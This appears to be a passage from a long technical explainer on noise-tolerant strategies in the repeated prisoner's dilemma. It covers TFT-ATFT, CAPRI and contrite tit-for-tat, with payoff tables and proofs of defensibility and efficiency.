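Generous strategies also do well in experiments with people. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak describe two experiments in which participants unknowingly played against a program that used either an extortionate or a generous zero-determinant strategy. The extortionate program outscored every person it played, but the generous one earned more on average. People facing extortion could match the program's payoff only by defecting, and many gave up points to do so. The effect disappeared when participants knew that they were playing a computer. Van Lange,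 Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict TFT, and recommend generosity as the remedy.

None of this helps a player that is judged on whether it outscores its opponents, as in a head-to-head match or a very small population. In those settings, each of the defector's 4 extra points counts as much as the 1 point the forgiving player loses.

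The comparison with TFT also overstates the benefit of forgiveness, because TFT does poorly once players slip. TFT-ATFT, the two-round strategy of Yi and colleagues, earns 2.91 per round with itself at the same slip rate and about 1 against AllD. Generous TFT earns only 0.06 more per round when each strategy plays itself, and about 0.32 less against AllD. Forgiving one defection in three is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one co-player in six always defects.

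## Two rounds of memory: tit-for-tat combined with its opposite

TFT-ATFT corrects only its user's own mistakes and responds to the co-player's defections as ordinary TFT would, whereas a generous player lets some of them pass. Yi and colleagues built it from TFT and its opposite, anti-tit-for-tat (ATFT), which defects after the co-player cooperates and cooperates after the co-player defects. A player uses TFT until it makes a mistake, switches to ATFT to repair it, and then returns to TFT. The strategy specifies a move for each of the 16 two-round states, and each move follows from one of the requirements.

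### Noticing one's own mistake

Suppose A plays TFT without slips, starting from (cc, cc). Whatever B does, only eight states can occur: (cc, cc), (cc, cd), (cd, dc), (cd, dd), (dc, cc), (dc, cd), (dd, dc) and (dd, dd). In all eight, A's last move matches B's move from the round before, because A copied it. Keeping TFT's moves in these states protects A in normal play, since A answers each of B's defections in the next round.

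In the other eight states the two moves differ, so A cannot have been following TFT in the last round. A player who remembers only one round can't make this comparison. If A has just defected while B cooperated, A may have been retaliating or may have defected by mistake, and the player needs the round before to tell which. In (cd, dc), A's defection followed TFT because B had defected first, whereas in (cd, cc) A defected although B had cooperated in both rounds.

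### Repairing a single slip

After A defects by accident during mutual cooperation, A is in state (cd, cc). If B uses the same strategy, it plays TFT throughout because it has made no mistake. Yi and colleagues found A's moves by following both choices at each step and discarding any that failed to restore cooperation. The table shows the state each choice leads to, with the surviving choice in bold.

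| A's state | If A cooperates | If A defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (cd, cc) | (dc, cd), the retaliation cycle | **(dd, cd)** |
| (dd, cd) | **(dc, dd)** | (dd, dd), mutual defection |
| (dc, dd) | **(cc, dc)** | (cd, dc), the retaliation cycle |
| (cc, dc) | **(cc, cc)** | (cd, cc), back to the start |

Here is the whole repair, with A's slip in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
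| A's move | c | **d** | d | c | c | c |
| B's move | c | c | d | d | c | c |
| A's payoff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Over rounds 2 to 4, each player gets 6 points instead of 9. Together they make an average of 2e slips per round, so each loses 6e points per round to repairs, or 0.06 at e = 0.01. The repair only requires B to play TFT, so it also works when B is an ordinary TFT player.

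A could avoid defecting on purpose in round 3, right after its mistaken defection, by cooperating in rounds 3 and 4 and letting B's retaliation pass. Each player would then lose only 1 point. But after round 3 A would be in (dc, cd), one of the eight TFT states, in which A's last move matches B's earlier one, so A would have no record of the slip. To complete this shorter repair, A would have to cooperate in (dc, cd) every time, including when B had brought that state about on purpose.

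Murase and Baek point out that B could exploit this repeatedly. For example, B could alternate between cooperating and defecting:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | d | c | c | c |
| B's move | c | d | c | d |
| A's payoff | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The pattern repeats every four rounds, with average payoffs of 2 for A and 3.25 for B. A avoids this problem by playing the opposite of B's last move, which makes A's move differ from B's move in the round before. In the next round, A can tell from this mismatch that a repair is under way.

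### The last four entries

If both players slip in the same round during mutual cooperation, each is in (cd, cd). Defecting there would lead to lasting mutual defection, so both must cooperate, which takes them to (dc, dc). Defecting in that state would lead back to (cd, cd), so both must cooperate again. Cooperation therefore resumes in the round after the double slip, and each player loses 2 points.

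The state (dd, cc) arises when B doesn't retaliate against A's accidental defection. With only two rounds of memory, A cannot tell whether B is an unconditional cooperator or has also made a mistake, but A keeps defecting for as long as B cooperates, which makes the strategy distinguishable. If B is a TFT-ATFT player who failed to retaliate by accident, B defects in the next round, and the players return to cooperation one round late.

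The state (cc, dd) arises when A has cooperated twice to make amends and B has defected both times. If A kept playing the opposite of B's last move, B could keep A cooperating forever by always defecting. A therefore goes back to TFT and defects.

The complete strategy is below, with bold type for the five moves that differ from TFT's.

| A's last two moves | B played cc | B played cd | B played dc | B played dd |
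| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cc | c | d | c | d |
| cd | **d** | **c** | c | d |
| dc | c | d | c | **c** |
| dd | **d** | **c** | c | d |

In words:

1. Copy the co-player's last move.
2. After noticing a mistake of your own, do the opposite of the co-player's last move instead.
3. Go back to copying once both players have cooperated in the same round, or once the co-player has defected twice in a row while you cooperated.

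The table says nothing about the first two rounds, in which a player should cooperate and then play TFT.

### What an opponent can take

The loop test looks for a repeating pattern in which B defects more often than A. The eight TFT states lead only to one another, and every loop among them totals zero. The only other loop is the state (dd, cc) repeating, in which A exploits B every round, for a total of +1. No loop has a negative total, so TFT-ATFT is defensible.

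Yi and colleagues explain the design in terms of which states B can bring about. A repair starts in (cd, cc) or (cd, cd). No arrow in the graph leads into either state, because TFT-ATFT never calls for defection after a round of mutual cooperation, so play reaches them only when A defects by mistake. The later states of the repair follow from these two or from another mistake by A, and once play has left those later states, B cannot return it to them. A can therefore cooperate with a defecting co-player in (dd, cd) and (dc, dd) without letting B exploit this repeatedly.

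B can still exploit a repair already under way. In the next table, A defects by mistake in round 2, and B defects once more in round 5, when it should have gone back to cooperating.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | **d** | d | c | c | d | c |
| B's move | c | d | d | d | c | c |
| A's payoff | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

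After round 5, B is 5 points ahead, the same lead it could have gained by defecting without waiting for a slip. If B then accepts A's retaliation in round 6, each has 14 points over the six rounds, compared with 15 if B had let the repair finish. If B keeps defecting, it stays 5 points ahead but gets only 1 point per round.

B doesn't gain by pretending to have slipped, either. If it defects on purpose and then imitates the repair, it gets 6 points over three rounds instead of 9. B loses less by accepting the retaliation at once, but it still gets only 5 points over two rounds instead of 6.

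A single slip in any of the 16 states makes A lose at most 10 points relative to B, so B's long-run lead is at most 10e per round. A loses the full 10 points when it accidentally cooperates against AllD, because it then cooperates a second time in (dc, dd). AllD's lead comes very close to the limit. At e = 0.01, AllD gets about 1.11 per round and TFT-ATFT about 1.01, while plain TFT would get 1.02 against AllD's 1.07.

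### The strategy as a four-state machine

Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, shortened the 16-entry table by a standard method from computer science. They merged any two histories that lead to the same move now and the same moves in future, whatever the co-player does. The result is a machine with four internal states, numbered here as in their paper.

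| Internal state | Move | Next, if B cooperates | Next, if B defects | Histories merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | c | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | d | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | d | 4 | 5 | (cd, cc), (dd, cc) |
| 5 | c | 0 | 0 | (cd, cd), (dd, cd) |

States 0 and 1 alone are TFT. A moves to state 4 after defecting by accident while B cooperates, and keeps defecting there until B defects. In state 5, A cooperates and then returns to state 0 even if B has defected. Murase and Baek emphasize this last step because A accepts B's punishment without retaliating.

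During a repair, A's internal state goes 0, 4, 5, 0 and B's goes 0, 1, 1, 0, so both return to state 0 at the same time.

The four-state machine doesn't account for mistakes by A, the player using it. Including them takes six states, because A's response to its own accidental cooperation depends on the round before it. If both players defected in that round, A ignores B's next defection. If A cooperated while B defected, A continues playing TFT. The six-state machine includes everything in the 16-entry table.

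### Escaping from mutual defection, and falling into it

Two TFT-ATFT players who are defecting keep doing so until one of them cooperates by accident:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | d | **c** | c | c |
| B's move | d | d | c | c |

In round 3, B copies A's accidental cooperation. A cooperates again because its state is (dc, dd), the same as in the third step of the repair. If A defected instead, the players would enter the retaliation cycle. Cooperating in this state therefore gets two players using this strategy out of mutual defection, although it loses a player an extra point against AllD.

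A single slip by either player also ends the retaliation cycle and always leads to cooperation, which is not true of two TFT players. TFT-ATFT therefore passes the slip-counting test, since one slip is enough to reach cooperation from either trap and two are needed to leave cooperation.

Those two slips must come from the same player, in quick succession. Suppose A has slipped and the repair is under way.

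| Round after the slip | Intended moves (A, B) | If A slips again | If B slips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | d, d | Retaliation cycle | Repair takes a round longer |
| 2 | c, d | Mutual defection | Repair finishes a round early |
| 3 | c, c | Retaliation cycle | Repair starts again, with B making amends |

The chance of such a double slip is 2e × 3e = 6e² per round, and each trap lasts about 1/(2e) rounds. At e = 0.01, the players spend about 2 per cent of rounds in the retaliation cycle and 1 per cent in mutual defection, which lowers each player's average payoff by 0.03. Repairs lower it by another 0.06, to 2.91.

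A defensible strategy with two rounds of memory cannot guarantee that cooperation survives any two slips. In their work on games with more than two players, Murase and Baek prove that if a defensible strategy's cooperation survives any k slips, its memory must be longer than k rounds. Roughly, a player who has defected by mistake k times in a row needs to remember one more round to see that nothing provoked the defections.

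### Play against AllC and other co-players

Against AllC, play has two lasting patterns, mutual cooperation and A's one-sided defection in (dd, cc).

- Mutual cooperation ends when A defects by accident and B does not retaliate, which happens at a rate of e per round. An accidental defection by B changes nothing for long, because A retaliates once and B goes on cooperating.
- One-sided defection ends when either player slips, at a rate of 2e per round. If A cooperates by accident, A simply continues. If B defects by accident, A takes it for retaliation and makes amends.

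One-sided defection therefore lasts half as long as cooperation on average, and A exploits B in a third of all rounds as e goes to zero. A averages (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 5 = 3.67 and B averages (2/3) × 3 = 2. At e = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds at a time and exploitation about 50. In a 50-round game at this error rate that begins with cooperation, there is less time for an error to start the exploitation, and A exploits B in about 16 per cent of rounds.

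A lone AllC player among TFT-ATFT players thus earns about 2 while the others earn 2.91 with each other, so AllC cannot drift in as it does among TFT players. The exploitation stops as soon as B defects, because one defection takes A out of (dd, cc). B can then recover at most 10 points before A returns to TFT.

The next table lists the limits for other co-players as e goes to zero, found by counting slips in the same way. The last column shows what TFT would earn against each one.

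| Co-player | TFT-ATFT earns | Co-player earns | TFT would earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFT-ATFT | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| TFT | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| AllC | 3.67 | 2 | 3 |
| AllD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TFT-ATFT does at least as well as TFT in every row. With a TFT co-player it can repair its own slips but not the co-player's, so the pair spends 7/12 of the time cooperating, a third in the retaliation cycle and the rest in mutual defection. It does worse with win-stay, lose-shift. When win-stay, lose-shift defects by accident, the two players fall into a three-round pattern of mutual defection followed by one exploitation each way. They spend half their time in this pattern, which averages 2 points per round.

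### The search through all two-round strategies

The derivation assumed that A should normally play TFT. An exhaustive search does not need this assumption, and it is feasible for a memory of two rounds.

There are 7,639 efficient strategies and 2,144 defensible ones, but only eight are both, and four of those eight are also distinguishable. If efficiency and defensibility were unrelated, about 250 strategies would have both properties, so the two requirements conflict strongly.

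Yi and colleagues report that the four distinguishable strategies differ only in their moves in (cd, cd) and (dc, dc), the two states that follow a simultaneous slip. All four are efficient because simultaneous slips are so rare that the payoff lost by getting stuck after one shrinks as e goes to zero. Yi and colleagues also required cooperation to return after a simultaneous slip, which leaves only TFT-ATFT. This requirement has some practical value, since at e = 0.01 a player who defected in (cd, cd) would fall into mutual defection after each simultaneous slip and lose about another 0.01 per round.

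The other four friendly rivals are the same strategies except that they cooperate in (dd, cc). They stop after two defections if the co-player hasn't retaliated, so they don't exploit AllC for long. They are still efficient and defensible, and a user who meets harmless cooperators and has no reason to fear drift might prefer them. Each loses only about 0.005 per round against itself at e = 0.01.

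All eight strategies therefore agree on 13 of the 16 moves, including TFT's moves in its eight states. With two rounds of memory, a friendly rival must be a variant of TFT.

### Learning players and larger groups

In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) asked which strategies two learning players could settle on. The players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy after every possible history, with later rounds counting for less. They can settle on a shared strategy only if it is the best reply to itself after every history. Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and the all-or-none strategy of order 2 can meet this condition if future rounds carry enough weight, but TFT-ATFT cannot.

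The reason lies in the states (dd, cd) and (dd, dd). If B plays TFT-ATFT, B defects next in both. B's moves after that depend only on the most recent round, which was mutual defection in both states, and on the rounds still to come. A therefore faces the same future from either state, so whichever move is better in one is better in the other. But TFT-ATFT cooperates in (dd, cd) and defects in (dd, dd). All eight friendly rivals make these same two moves, so none of them qualifies.

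In both states the better move is to cooperate if the weight w on the next round exceeds 1/3, as in the test for subgame perfection. A learner facing a TFT-ATFT player would therefore learn to offer cooperation during mutual defection. That is sensible against this co-player, but if the learner kept the rest of the table and then met AllD, it would cooperate in two of every four rounds. AllD would average 3 and the learner 0.5, the same as when AllD plays against win-stay, lose-shift. Two players who both keep to TFT-ATFT avoid this problem, but the strategy may not survive among players who keep adjusting their rules to the latest opponent.

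The strategy also fails in groups of three, where players contribute to a common pool and each does better by holding back. Murase and Baek considered treating the other two players as a single opponent. When one player defects by mistake, the other two retaliate together. Each then sees the other defecting and keeps defecting in self-defence, so the first player's attempt to make amends cannot restore cooperation.

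Two rounds of memory are not enough for three players. Murase and Baek checked all 1.1 trillion such strategies and found 3,483,008 that are defensible, but none that is also efficient. In mutual defection, a player who sees one other player cooperate must go on defecting, because the third may be an unconditional defector. Leaving mutual defection therefore takes at least two slips, and cooperation can prevail only if it survives any two slips, which requires three rounds of memory. By the same argument, a friendly rival for n players needs a memory of at least n rounds.

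## Three rounds of memory: CAPRI and the other strategies that pass both tests

Friendly rivals with three rounds of memory are more varied than those with two, which are all variants of TFT. Yi and colleagues had suspected that friendly rivals with longer memories would also be TFT variants, but Murase and Baek showed otherwise. Using a supercomputer, they searched all 2<sup>64</sup> (about 1.84×10<sup>19</sup>) strategies with three rounds of memory and found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, of which 4,261,844,305,281 are also distinguishable. About one strategy in 2.6 million is a friendly rival, compared with one in 8,192 for two rounds.

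### How the search discarded most strategies

A three-round strategy assigns c or d to each of 64 states, so the strategies form a tree that forks in two at each of 64 levels. Murase and Baek could discard a whole branch whenever the loop test found a losing loop among the moves fixed so far, because fixing more moves adds arrows to the graph but never removes any.

If A cooperates in (ccc, ddd) and B keeps defecting, play stays in that state and B exploits A in every round. This rules out the half of all strategies that cooperate there, about 9×10<sup>18</sup>, whatever their other 63 moves are.

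There are 256 ways to choose A's moves in the eight states where B has just defected three times, and only 16 of them lead to permanent defection against AllD from every starting point. Each of the other 240 contains a losing loop, so this requirement alone eliminates 15 of every 16 strategies. Slip counting then shows which of the defensible strategies are also efficient.

### What the survivors have in common

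All the distinguishable friendly rivals share only four moves:

- They cooperate in (ccc, ccc), because otherwise two users could not keep cooperating.
- They defect in (ccc, ddd), for the reason given above.
- They defect in (ddd, ddd). A player who cooperated there would return to cooperation again and again against AllD.
- They defect in (cdd, ddd), the only state from which a player facing AllD can enter (ddd, ddd).

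By contrast, the eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory agree on 13 moves out of 16.

The strategies also differ in how they recover from a mistake. Murase and Baek counted 839 patterns by which two players using the same distinguishable strategy return to cooperation after one of them defects by mistake. These are the six most common, starting with the mistaken defection. The last column compares the pair's total with 6 points per round.

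| Player who slipped | Other player | Share of strategies | Points lost by the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d c | c d | 21.3% | 2 |
| d c d | c d d | 12.2% | 6 |
| d d c | c d d | 10.3% | 6 |
| d c c d | c d c d | 9.6% | 6 |
| d c c d d | c d c d d | 5.3% | 10 |
| d c c d | c d d d | 4.3% | 7 |

TFT-ATFT uses the pattern d d c against c d d. The two-round pattern at the top is the shortest possible, because the other player must defect at least once to win back the 5 points it lost. Strategies need three rounds of memory to use the two-round pattern safely, as ES1 and CAPRI do.

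### CAPRI's five rules

Murase and Baek singled out CAPRI because its rules are easy to put into words. The name comes from their initials.

1. **Cooperate** as long as both players have been cooperating.
2. **Accept** punishment. After defecting by mistake, cooperate, and go on cooperating when the co-player retaliates.
3. **Punish** a co-player who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
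4. **Recover**. If either player cooperates during mutual defection, cooperate.
5. **In** all other cases, defect.

The rules summarize the table below, which gives A's move in every case. Rows show A's last three moves and columns show B's, oldest first. The small numbers show which rule applies, and a dash means that A defects under rule 5.

| A \ B | ccc | ccd | cdc | cdd | dcc | dcd | ddc | ddd |
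| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ccc** | c<sup>1</sup> | d<sup>3</sup> | – | – | c<sup>2,4</sup> | – | – | – |
| **ccd** | c<sup>2</sup> | – | c<sup>3</sup> | – | – | – | – | – |
| **cdc** | – | c<sup>2</sup> | – | – | c<sup>3</sup> | – | – | – |
| **cdd** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **dcc** | c<sup>3,4</sup> | – | c<sup>2</sup> | – | c<sup>4</sup> | – | c<sup>4</sup> | – |
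| **dcd** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **ddc** | – | – | – | – | c<sup>4</sup> | – | c<sup>4</sup> | c<sup>4</sup> |
| **ddd** | – | – | – | – | – | – | c<sup>4</sup> | – |

CAPRI cooperates in only 14 of the 64 states. The table does not define the opening moves, and the natural choice is to start as if both players had cooperated in the previous three rounds.

### The two-round repair

Here two CAPRI players are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 1. Each state is written from the point of view of the player about to move.

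| Round | A's state | A's move | B's state | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (ccc, ccc) | **d** (slip) | (ccc, ccc) | c | 5, 0 |
| 2 | (ccd, ccc) | c | (ccc, ccd) | d | 0, 5 |
| 3 | (cdc, ccd) | c | (ccd, cdc) | c | 3, 3 |
| 4 | (dcc, cdc) | c | (cdc, dcc) | c | 3, 3 |
| 5 | (ccc, dcc) | c | (dcc, ccc) | c | 3, 3 |

Over rounds 1 and 2 each player gets 5 points instead of 6. TFT-ATFT's repair takes three rounds and costs each player 3 points.

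In round 3, A must cooperate despite B's retaliation. A player with two rounds of memory would see (dc, cd). As the previous section showed, an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting can bring about the same state on purpose. A third round of memory lets A distinguish the two cases. After A's own slip the state is (cdc, ccd), in which B has defected only once. Against an alternator it is (cdc, dcd), because B had already defected two rounds earlier, and CAPRI defects. From then on B's last three moves are always cdc or dcd, and CAPRI never cooperates again without a slip. CAPRI averages 3 points per round and the alternator 0.5.

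### Why no opponent gets more than 5 points ahead

Defensibility can be checked by hand from the table. A co-player can exploit CAPRI only in the 14 states where it cooperates, and the arrows show that eight of these arise only after an error by the CAPRI player. These eight include all four states of rule 2, so a co-player cannot make CAPRI accept punishment at will.

The other six are (ccc, ccc), the three states in which CAPRI resumes cooperating after punishing, and two in which it recovers from mutual defection. If B defects in one of these states, B goes 5 points ahead and CAPRI defects in the next round.

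- If B had been cooperating for the previous two rounds and cooperates again now, B gives back the 5 points and play returns to cooperation.
- Otherwise CAPRI goes on defecting until it reaches (ddd, ddc). To bring about that state, B must cooperate while CAPRI defects, which also gives back the 5 points.

B's lead therefore never exceeds 5 points between slips, the same limit as for TFT. B can defect at most every third round without ending cooperation. If B defects that often, both players average 2.67 points per round, so B would do better to cooperate throughout.

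A slip by the CAPRI player lets B get slightly further ahead. The worst case is an accidental cooperation against AllD. CAPRI then cooperates once more in (ddc, ddd), in case the co-player is willing to cooperate, and ends up 10 points behind, just as TFT-ATFT does.

### Almost endless exploitation of AllC

Rule 2 is designed for opponents that punish mistakes. Suppose B plays AllC, and A defects by mistake and then cooperates. B does not retaliate, so the state becomes (cdc, ccc). No rule for cooperation covers this state, so A defects. A also defects in the states that follow, (dcd, ccc), (cdd, ccc) and (ddd, ccc). B's history stays ccc, so A goes on exploiting B.

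No single slip ends this. If A cooperates by accident, the state becomes (ddc, ccc) and A goes back to defecting. If B defects by accident, A carries on as before. Tracing every pair of slips through the table shows three ways out:

- A cooperates by accident in two rounds running.
- B defects by accident in two rounds running.
- B defects by accident, and A cooperates by accident two rounds later.

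Each has probability e² per round, so exploitation lasts about 1/(3e²) rounds. At e = 0.01 that is about 3,300 rounds, whereas cooperation lasts about 100. A exploits B in 97 per cent of rounds and averages a payoff of about 4.9, while B averages about 0.1. TFT-ATFT exploits AllC in only a third of rounds because a single error by either player ends the exploitation.

This protects a population of CAPRI players very strongly against the drift to AllC, but it also hurts co-players who mean no harm. The difference between CAPRI and TFT-ATFT is smaller in short games. Over 50 rounds that begin with cooperation, CAPRI exploits AllC in about 20 per cent of rounds and TFT-ATFT does so in 16 per cent.

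About 2.8 trillion of the three-round friendly rivals are not distinguishable, so they gain no lasting advantage over AllC. Murase and Baek later designed a version of CAPRI for groups of any size, which is milder than the original when there are two players. It returns to cooperation after a single unpunished slip and starts exploiting AllC only after two slips close together, so neither cooperation nor exploitation disappears as slips become rare.

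### Between grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Murase and Baek note that CAPRI is closer to grim trigger than to TFT. It cooperates as long as the co-player does and defects when the co-player does anything unexpected. Unlike grim trigger, CAPRI forgives a single defection after punishing it, and it can leave mutual defection.

However, a co-player who has provoked lasting defection can restore cooperation only by defecting for two rounds while CAPRI is also defecting, and then cooperating. If B defects twice in a row during mutual cooperation and then cooperates for good, CAPRI defects against it indefinitely. But if B defects three times in a row and then cooperates, CAPRI cooperates in the following round. TFT-ATFT does not have this quirk because it copies the co-player's last move except during its repairs.

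The next table gives the average payoff of each strategy against six co-players as e goes to zero, found by tracing slips as before.

| Co-player | CAPRI earns | TFT-ATFT earns | Grim trigger earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPRI | 3 | 2.33 | 1 |
| TFT-ATFT | 2.33 | 3 | 1 |
| TFT | 2 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| AllC | 5 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| AllD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CAPRI earns more than TFT-ATFT from players it can exploit. After a slip by either side, win-stay, lose-shift settles into alternating between cooperation and defection while CAPRI defects in every round, which gives CAPRI an average of 3 per round and its co-player 0.5. CAPRI does worse with players who reciprocate. When a TFT player defects by accident, CAPRI punishes it, the TFT player copies the punishment, and CAPRI treats that as a new offence and keeps defecting until it cooperates by accident, which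 restores cooperation. The pair spends half its time in mutual defection, and each player averages 2, less than the 2.25 that two TFT players earn.

Murase and Baek speculate that CAPRI is close to the best friendly rival, because its repair is the shortest possible, it outperforms a wide range of strategies, and its rules are simple. The first reason holds only for isolated slips. Under Rule 5, CAPRI players treat almost any second slip during a repair as an attack, so at e = 0.01 they often fall into mutual defection and average about 2.85 with each other, compared with 2.91 for TFT-ATFT. The second reason rests on results against co-players whose moves Murase and Baek drew at random. Few of these co-players reciprocate, and a strict strategy does well against them.

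### When two friendly rivals meet

Efficiency applies only when both players use the same strategy. Two different friendly rivals, such as CAPRI and TFT-ATFT, may not be efficient when they play each other.

If the CAPRI player defects by mistake, TFT-ATFT retaliates once, as TFT would, CAPRI accepts the punishment, and both cooperate from the third round on. The players do not return to cooperation if the TFT-ATFT player makes the mistake. In this table, A uses CAPRI, B uses TFT-ATFT, and B defects by mistake in round 1.

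| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move (CAPRI) | c | d | d | d | d | d |
| B's move (TFT-ATFT) | **d** | d | c | c | d | d |
| A's payoff | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B's payoff | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B's defection in round 2 is the first step of its repair, but CAPRI would have cooperated at that point, so A sees two defections in a row and applies rule 5. B then cooperates in rounds 3 and 4. A's state before round 4 is (cdd, ddc), but rule 4 requires (ddd, ddc), so B has started cooperating one round too early. By round 5, B has cooperated twice while A defected, so TFT-ATFT goes back to copying A. Both players then defect until the next slip.

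Either player can end the mutual defection by cooperating accidentally.

- If A slips, A cooperates again in (ddc, ddd), B copies A's accidental cooperation, and both continue to cooperate.
- If B slips, A responds with cooperation in (ddd, ddc), B cooperates again in (dc, dd), and both continue to cooperate.

The two therefore leave cooperation at a rate of e per round, because only B's slips end it, and leave mutual defection at a rate of 2e. At e = 0.01, spells of cooperation last about 100 rounds and spells of mutual defection about 50. No other pattern can last, since from each of CAPRI's 14 cooperative states the moves lead either to cooperation or to mutual defection. The two players thus cooperate two thirds of the time, and each averages (2 × 3 + 1)/3 = 2.33 points per round.

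This matches a remark by Murase and Baek, who describe CAPRI as behaving like grim trigger against most other strategies while cooperating fully with itself. The result also holds for all eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory, because the trace passes through none of the three states in which they differ. Mismatches are probably also common among the three-round strategies. Given the shares in the table of repair patterns, two distinguishable friendly rivals drawn at random would use different patterns about nine times in ten. Different patterns don't always clash, as CAPRI's slip shows, but nothing in the definitions prevents it.

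Both strategies are defensible, so neither player loses to the other here, but both miss out on cooperation, and either would gain by adopting the other's strategy. In a mixed population of the two, whichever is clearly more common earns more, because its users meet each other more often. CAPRI came out ahead in Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations that included both. Announcing a friendly rival strategy is therefore also useful because two well-meaning players need to settle on the same one.

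Murase and Baek see little reason to go beyond three rounds in two-person games. Friendly rivals become rarer as memory grows, so players who try strategies at random would hardly ever find them.

### More than two players

Like TFT-ATFT, CAPRI fails to repair slips in larger groups because the players who punish a slip see one another defect. The minimum memory of n rounds for n players follows from a theorem that a defensible strategy must remember more than k rounds if its cooperation survives any k slips. Murase and Baek prove it by showing how a shorter memory could be exploited. If a strategy remembers only k rounds and recovers from any k slips by one player, the other players could defect together until everyone is defecting, which puts them ahead. They could then return to cooperation with the same moves they would have made in response to k slips by the strategy's user. The user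 remembers only those k rounds, cannot distinguish them from the aftermath of its own mistakes, and cooperates again, so the others keep their lead and can repeat the process. With one more round of memory, the user would see that the sequence began in full defection. Three rounds are enough for three players, for whom Murase and Baek found at least 256 strategies that meet all three requirements. The version of CAPRI for n players needs 2n−1 rounds, which is five for three players and seven for four. It compares how often each player has defected since the last round of full cooperation, and those who have defected less keep punishing until the numbers are equal.

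## Keeping a record of conduct, and what happens when moves are misread

TFT-ATFT and CAPRI choose each move based on the last two or three rounds. A player can instead keep a short record of the whole game and update it after every round, without remembering the rounds themselves. Contrite tit-for-tat records which player is in the wrong, and cumulative reciprocity (CURE) counts how many more times one player has defected than the other. Both lose less payoff than TFT-ATFT or CAPRI when repairing slips. But they rely on the two players' records agreeing, and a misread move can make the records differ.

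### Contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Boyd (1989) and then Wu and Axelrod (1995) studied it further, and Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out its rules in full. Each player has a standing, which starts as good and changes after every round:

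- A player who cooperated is in good standing.
- A player who defected keeps a good standing if the co-player's was bad, because the defection was a fair punishment.
- A player who defected in any other situation is in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and the co-player's is bad. The table gives A's move for each pair of standings, and the new pair after each possible outcome. Each pair lists A's standing or move first.

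| Standings before the round | A plays | after (c, c) | after (c, d) | after (d, c) | after (d, d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good, good | c | good, good | good, bad | bad, good | bad, bad |
| good, bad | d | good, good | good, bad | good, good | good, bad |
| bad, good | c | good, good | good, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| bad, bad | c | good, good | good, bad | bad, good | bad, bad |

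No referee assigns the standings. Each player works them out from the moves, so the two agree as long as they see the same moves. Here A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | c | **d** | c | c |
| B's move | c | c | d | c |
| Standings afterwards (A, B) | good, good | bad, good | good, good | good, good |
| Payoffs (A, B) | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

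After a slip, A accepts one punishment, and each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. CAPRI repairs a slip the same way, but two contrite players cannot get stuck, because one round without slips returns both to good standing from any of the four pairs of standings. A second slip by A in round 3 only lengthens the repair by a round, and if B fails to punish, A's cooperation still restores A's good standing. Contrite tit-for-tat is therefore efficient. At e = 0.01, two players using it average 2.98 points per round, compared with 2.91 for TFT-ATFT and 2.85 for CAPRI.

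In the loop test, the graph's nodes are the pairs of standings. A's standing becomes bad only when A slips, so between slips B can reach only the top two rows of the table. From good standing, B can defect once and gain 5 points. A then defects until B cooperates, which gives back the 5 points and returns play to the first row. No loop has a negative total, so the strategy is also defensible. It loses 5 points when it accidentally cooperates against AllD, half as much as TFT-ATFT or CAPRI loses, because a contrite player in good standing does not cooperate a second time.

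### Punishment that both players accept

Contrite tit-for-tat, unlike TFT, is subgame perfect. Boerlijst and colleagues describe Sugden's proof, which compares following the rule with departing from it for each pair of standings. The comparisons below use the usual payoffs and a weight w on the next round.

- If both standings are good, defecting brings 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. That is a loss if w is above 2/3. The same holds if both are bad.
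- If A's standing is bad and B's is good, A gets 0 by accepting the punishment. Defecting instead brings 1 now but only postpones the punishment, so accepting is better if w is above 1/3.
- If A's standing is good and B's is bad, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. It has no later cost, because B cooperates and regards the punishment as fair.

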